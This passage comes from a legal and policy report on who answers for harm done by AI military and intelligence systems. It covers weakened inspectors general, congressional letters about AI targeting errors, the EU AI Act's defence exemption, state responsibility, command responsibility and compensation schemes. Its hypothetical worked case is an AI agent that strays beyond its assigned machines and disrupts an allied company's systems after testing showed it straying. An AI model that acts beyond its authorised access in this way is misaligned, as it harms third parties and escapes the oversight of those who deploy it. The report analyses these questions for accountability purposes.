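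Political pressure has weakened these offices further. President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025 and at least four more afterwards, according to *Undoing Accountability*, Pasternak's report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. A judge ruled the January dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight inspectors general who sued. The Pentagon inspector general's staff fell by about 14%, from 1,874 in 2024 to 1,616 in 2026. Pasternak also questions the independence of Trump's replacements. Fox, for example, had advised the director of national intelligence before he became her watchdog, though his testimony was unflattering to the agencies.

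Members of both parties have complained about the Pentagon's watchdog. House Oversight Democrats (2025) objected to Hegseth's overhaul of the office. Grassley (2026), a Republican senator, accused the office of telling him that his committee had no business overseeing the Pentagon.

The DoD Office of Inspector General still examines AI programmes. A list from the office (2026) includes a joint evaluation, dated February 2026, of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was integrating Maven, the system that identifies potential targets. The evaluation is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found any faults. In November the office also began a broad audit of Pentagon contracts and investments, including AI deals, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that relayed a Bloomberg report. That audit will examine whether officials followed the rules when they awarded money,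 which is a separate question from whether the systems behave safely.

### Other watchdogs

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US body, reviews whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. Trump removed its Democratic members in January 2025, which left one member on a five-seat board that needs three for a quorum. Even at full strength, the board would be of limited use in the worked case, because its remit is counterterrorism and the agent was hunting network intruders.

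Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees GCHQ, has more suitable powers. It can require information from the agencies and publish its findings, once the prime minister has had sensitive material removed. But it is weakened by depending on the government. In 2025 the committee complained that it lacked resources and that its staff worked under the Cabinet Office, a department it is supposed to oversee. It could demand answers about an operation only after the operation had ended, although GCHQ could volunteer information earlier.

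A separate British watchdog, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, must inform a person harmed by an agency's serious error in using its surveillance or hacking powers when this is in the public interest. No congressional committee has such a duty. If an AI agent strayed into a British company's systems, that might count as a serious error, and the company would then at least know that it had a complaint to bring.

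### The senators' letter on AI errors

In September 2026, senior Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for an investigation of AI failures. They wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Reed announced the letter on 21 September, according to Targeted News Service. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that the senators wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access to two incidents, and to find out whether the government had concealed others.

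The first was the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The senators cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) put the dead at more than 165 and reported that people familiar with the preliminary findings had also blamed outdated intelligence. No public finding establishes how much AI contributed.

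The other incident nearly led to a confrontation with China. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays a CNN investigation into a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had put details of the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified it. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report, a format commanders are used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error.

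If these accounts are right, both incidents were plain errors rather than emergent behaviour. They are still relevant to the worked case because in each one people acted on a system's output without a reliable check, and Congress seems to have relied heavily on the press to learn about the incident. The ship incident happened in the spring, months before the letter.

No public reply to the senators had appeared by late November. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes a later letter from two House Democrats, who cited the same incidents and asked the White House for a briefing by 11 November. All five lawmakers were in the minority and could not force an answer. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their committee chairs will then have the power to issue subpoenas.

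Congress can also withhold money. Senators from both parties put provisions in the annual defence bill to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon releases its report on the school strike. This is more likely to get an answer than another letter, but it works only when legislators already know what to ask for. They knew about Minab because the deaths were public, but they would have no reason to ask if an agent had quietly disrupted a company and the company blamed its own equipment.

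### Rules and auditors that stop at the agency's door

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. The Union had limited authority to regulate national security, which remains a matter for member states. Because of the exemption, a European agency could commission the agent in the worked case without meeting the Act's requirements on risk management, record-keeping or human oversight.

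The exclusion has limits. If a police force later used the same agent for ordinary law enforcement, the Act could apply to that use. The laboratory would also keep its duties for the general-purpose model it sells to other customers. For the most powerful models, these duties include reporting serious incidents to EU officials. It is unclear whether a failure in a secret adaptation would count as an incident involving the general-purpose model, and the agency might forbid the laboratory from reporting it.

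American companies have accepted some outside scrutiny without a law requiring it. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor at each company. The Associated Press called it a plan to "self-police" in its headline.

An auditor with access to a laboratory's training records and test results could be valuable, because congressional committees and inspectors general seldom see them. But the accord covers the companies, not their government customers. In the worked case, the laboratory's auditor might find the two stray runs, and the agency's inspector general might find the approval file. Neither could compare the warning with the decision that followed it unless the auditor had a security clearance and both were allowed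 to share what they knew.

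## Responsibility between states and of commanders

The laboratory's auditor and the agency's inspector general both work for the side that built or used the agent. Neither represents the company in the allied country, but that company's government can. If the agency is American, the allied government can bring a claim against the United States under the rules on when a state must answer for harm abroad. International criminal law has separate rules on when commanders can go to prison for crimes their forces commit.

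### Whose conduct counts as the state's

The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding customary law. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Application of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, notes that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has done so for Articles 4 and 8.

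Under Article 2, a state is responsible for conduct that is *attributable* to it and that breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is a legal link between the conduct and the state, so an injured government can establish it without knowing which part of the training caused an AI agent's unintended behavior.

| Article | Whose conduct | What the injured state must show |
|---|---|---|
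| 4 | Organs of the state, such as a ministry, an army or an intelligence agency | That the body is an organ and acted in its official capacity |
| 5 | Other bodies to which the law gives public powers, including private companies | That the body was using those powers at the time |
| 8 | Private people or companies | That they acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in the conduct that did the harm |

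Under Article 7, an organ's official acts count as the state's even if the organ exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions. In the *Caire* case of 1929, a claims commission held Mexico responsible after two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. It did so because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that the state had given them.

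An AI agent that a government agency runs falls under Article 4, whatever the agent does. The Commission assumed that states act only through people, but an AI agent can be treated as equipment of the agency whose officials approved it, started it and left it running. Malik and colleagues argue that when a military cyber command deploys an autonomous system, attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the action. This seems right, since a government is already responsible for the actions of officers who disobey orders.

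Under Article 47, if two governments ran the agent together, the injured state could hold either of them responsible, though it could not recover more than its loss. That would have helped a victim of Stuxnet, because the malware's reported makers disagreed about who had changed the code.

### The same agent in a contractor's hands

If the integrator's employees instead run the agent from their own offices, Article 5 would apply only if the law had given the company a public power. In the Commission's example of a railway company with police powers, the state is responsible for the company's policing but not for its ticket sales. An ordinary contract to protect a network probably confers no such power, so the allied government would have to rely on Article 8.

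The ICJ set a demanding test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held that even general control over such a dependent force did not make its abuses American conduct. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

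In its 1999 *Tadić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control". But the tribunal was deciding whether a war counted as international, and the ICJ kept its own test for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia.

The ICJ's test is badly suited to emergent behaviour. The International Law Commission does not attribute to a state conduct that was only peripheral to an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control". An agent that leaves its assigned machines and disrupts a third party's systems fits that description fairly well. The Commission adds that a state giving lawful instructions to private people does not generally take on the risk that those people will carry them out unlawfully. However, the state would be responsible if the agency's own analysts had effective control of the search, even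 if the agent ignored a particular instruction.

An agency could therefore reduce its government's exposure by supervising its contractor less. *Nicaragua* partly addresses this problem, because the Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras. The agency's decision to give a contractor an AI agent that had strayed in testing would likewise be the state's own conduct. The allied government would still have to show that this decision broke a rule of international law.

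### Attribution without a breach

Conduct can be attributable to a state and still be lawful. The Commission did not make intent, carelessness or damage a general condition of responsibility. Whether any of them matters depends on the particular rule.

| Rule | What a breach requires | Could an unforeseen act by an agent breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for another state's sovereignty | Harmful interference on its territory, though states disagree about whether this rule covers cyber operations | Perhaps, even without intent |
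| Non-intervention | Coercing another state in its own affairs | Almost certainly not |
| Ban on attacking civilians in war | Making civilians the object of an attack | Disputed |
| Precautions in attack | Failing to take feasible steps to protect civilians | Only if people were careless |
| Duty not to let one's territory be used to harm other states | Knowing of the danger and failing to act | Yes, if officials knew and did nothing |

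The dispute over the ban on attacking civilians is about what it means to make someone the "object" of an attack. Albader imagines a state that deploys an autonomous weapon to save lives, but the weapon malfunctions and attacks everyone, including civilians. She thinks the state is responsible, as it would be for a malfunction in any other weapon. The opposing argument is that nobody aimed at the civilians. If a guided missile fails in flight and hits a house, many lawyers would call it an accident, provided the crew had taken reasonable precautions.

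That comparison works for a missile because a person chose its target. When a weapon selects its own targets, that selection is the only aiming done at the moment of attack. A state that delegates the choice should be as responsible for it as if an officer had made it. Otherwise, the state could hold itself to a lower legal standard by buying a more autonomous weapon. This is an argument about what the law should be, and no international court has settled the question.

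The duty to take precautions is easier to apply, because people breach it if they ignore a known kind of failure. An agency that takes reasonable care might comply with this duty and still cause terrible harm.

A state might also plead *force majeure*. Under Article 23, this defence requires an irresistible or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. It fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation, or if the state had assumed the risk.

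Albader argues that the defence should not cover mistakes by autonomous weapons. She cites a 1906 incident in which a French warship at firing practice killed an American on another ship. France had not meant to hurt anyone, but it was responsible for its neglect and paid. The defence might succeed if bombs fell from a military aircraft in distress and the crew could not have avoided the emergency. An AI agent's malfunction looks more like the French case, because people chose its training, permissions and tests.

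Hegseth's acceptance of "imperfect alignment" probably does not rule out the defence as an assumption of risk. The Commission requires a state to assume the risk unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation, and Hegseth was writing to his own department. His memo would be better evidence that the government had foreseen the general danger.

### What a commander must know

State responsibility usually leads to payment or an apology, but *command responsibility* can send an individual to prison. It applies to superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control, if they knew about the crimes or met some lower standard of knowledge.

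Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces in the war of the 1990s. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sentenced him to 45 years in 2000, and its appeal judges reduced this to nine years in 2004. The tribunal's statute covered a commander who "had reason to know" of crimes. The trial judges had read this as "should have known", which would have covered a commander who carelessly failed to find out. The appeal judges rejected that reading and required that information available to the commander had put him on notice of offences.

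The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is stricter with military commanders than with other superiors. Under Article 28, commanders can be held responsible for crimes they "should have known" about in the circumstances at the time. For other superiors, prosecutors must show that the superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The civilian head of an intelligence agency could therefore have more protection than a general who commissioned the same system. The United States is not a party to the statute.

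Malik and colleagues warn that knowing what an autonomous system *could* do may not be enough for a conviction. They rely partly on the appeal judges' statement in *Blaškić* that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" does not suffice. But that passage concerns commanders who order crimes, and the judges required them to be aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime would follow. The warning is still sound, because a commander who reads in a manual that an agent can disable hospital computers does not learn that the agent is about to do so.

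Test results are better evidence than a list of abilities, but the law does not make clear whether a court should consider the likelihood of straying for each use or for the whole deployment. An agent that strays in 0.4% of runs is unlikely to stray in any particular run, but the chance that it strays at least once in 1,000 runs is about 98%. The whole deployment seems the better measure when a commander approves an agent once and lets it run all year. Even then, the commander would have notice only that the agent was likely to stray, and straying is not necessarily a crime.

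A more basic obstacle is that command responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate, and most war crimes require intent. Software cannot be guilty of a crime, so a commander may have no crime to answer for unless a person used the system criminally. The worked case would be even harder to prosecute on this basis, since nothing in its facts suggests a war.

### Paying without proof of fault

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. No individual could then be guilty of a war crime, so she proposed *war torts*, under which the state that used the weapon would pay.

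Crootof's first proposal covered serious violations of humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, so it left open the dispute about whether a malfunction is a violation. In *War Torts* (2022), she went further and proposed that states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts of war as well as unlawful ones, so that victims would no longer have to prove a breach.

As with a domestic no-fault scheme, the payments should not replace investigations or prosecutions, because a wealthy state might treat them as an ordinary cost. An enemy could also place its forces among civilians to increase the payments, so the rules would need to reduce a state's share when its enemy had deliberately endangered civilians. The American court that rejected the claims over Iran Air Flight 655 objected to singling out victims of carelessness for compensation, but Crootof's 2022 proposal would also cover other civilians.

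Political resistance may be the greatest obstacle to Crootof's plan. The United States has made condolence payments to civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, but at its own discretion and without accepting a legal duty. Under her plan, it would lose that discretion. The plan also covers only armed conflict, so it would not help a company whose computers an agent disrupts in peacetime.

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is a closer model for peacetime accidents. A state that launches a space object, or "procures" its launch, is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The state whose territory or facility is used for the launch is also absolutely liable. The injured state does not have to prove fault or exhaust remedies in foreign courts, but it must prove fault for damage in space.

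The word "procures" in the space treaty deals with the problem that Article 8 leaves open, because a government that buys a launch from a private company cannot avoid liability by showing that it had no control over the rocket. A similar AI treaty could make a state liable for harm abroad from any agent whose operation it had procured. Its drafters would need to define the term, because the space treaty does not and lawyers disagree about how much involvement it requires.

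Canada tested the convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Canada had also faced an argument over whether clean-up costs counted as "damage", which the convention limits to personal injury and harm to property. The same difficulty would arise under a treaty on AI if a company lost business while its computers were offline but undamaged.

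Tracing a satellite is also much easier than tracing an AI agent. States register their space objects, and it was clear which state owned the reactor that fell on Canada. A liability treaty for AI would achieve little without records that let a victim identify the agent and the government behind it.

Iran obtained a larger settlement over Flight 655, though no special treaty on liability applied. It sued the United States at the ICJ in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996, before the Court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million to resolve several disputes. Of this, $61.8 million was for the families of 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. The US government expressed deep regret but did not accept legal liability. The families received money nearly eight years after the shooting, and no international court decided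 whether the crew's mistake was unlawful.

### The weapons talks of November 2026

States had a chance to clarify some of this at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and decisions under the convention require consensus.

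Government experts have two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty mandate* (2026). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the UN human rights office had raised concerns about accountability before the meeting. The reported outcome contains no new rule on who must pay for a malfunction or when a commander is guilty, so existing law still applies.

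A binding treaty could make a breach much easier to prove. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. If states adopted one, a government would breach it by using such a weapon, and victims would not need to prove what anyone had intended. But the treaty talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, so even a strong treaty would probably not cover an AI agent that hunts network intruders. It would also bind only the states that joined.

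### The allied company's claim

The agency in the worked case runs its own agent, so the disruption of the allied company's systems is attributable to the United States under Article 4. But the allied government would first have to prove that the agent was the agency's. The company's logs might show traffic from an American government address. Malik and colleagues point out that the *Tallinn Manual*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats such an origin as "usually insufficient evidence".

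Breach would be harder to establish, and the result might depend on which ally made the claim. In 2018, Britain's attorney general said he was not persuaded that international law has a specific rule on sovereignty that prohibits cyber operations below the level of intervention. A British government would find it awkward to accuse the United States of breaking that rule. The French defence ministry took the opposite view in 2019, so France could make the claim without contradicting itself.

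*Force majeure* would be a poor defence for the United States, because the agency approved broad credentials after a warning that the agent strayed. If American officials learned that the agent was inside the company's systems and neither stopped it nor told anyone, the allied government could complain of that failure as well as the intrusion. It could cite the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known of mines in its waters and did not warn other states.

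A successful claim could be worth more than a lawsuit. Under Article 31 of the International Law Commission's (2001) rules, a responsible state must make full reparation for the injury. Compensation covers any loss that can be valued in money, including proven lost profits, so the company would not face the limits that many US states place on claims for purely financial loss. The United States could seek a reduction if the company's negligence had contributed to the damage.

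The company would normally have to try the American courts before its government took up the case. That requirement should not apply here, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes injuries abroad and the company had no connection with the United States before the agent arrived. Suing at home might not work either. Many countries lift a foreign state's immunity for injury or property damage on their own soil, but some require the person who caused the harm to have been there. In a similar case in 2017, an American federal appeals court held that Ethiopia was immune from a suit by a man in Maryland who accused it of putting spyware on his computer, because the wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States.

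The allied government might have no court to go to. The United States withdrew its general consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1985, during the *Nicaragua* case, so the ally would have to negotiate unless a treaty gave the Court power to hear the dispute.

NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, is a discouraging precedent for compensation. It caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries, according to the sources that Malik and colleagues cite. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, using evidence such as code and infrastructure that they linked to earlier attacks. No government is publicly known to have obtained compensation from Russia. An ally would have a better chance with the United States, which has paid for accidents before, but might prefer not to press a close intelligence partner in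 public. Even if it obtained a settlement, international law would not generally require the ally to pass the money on to the company.
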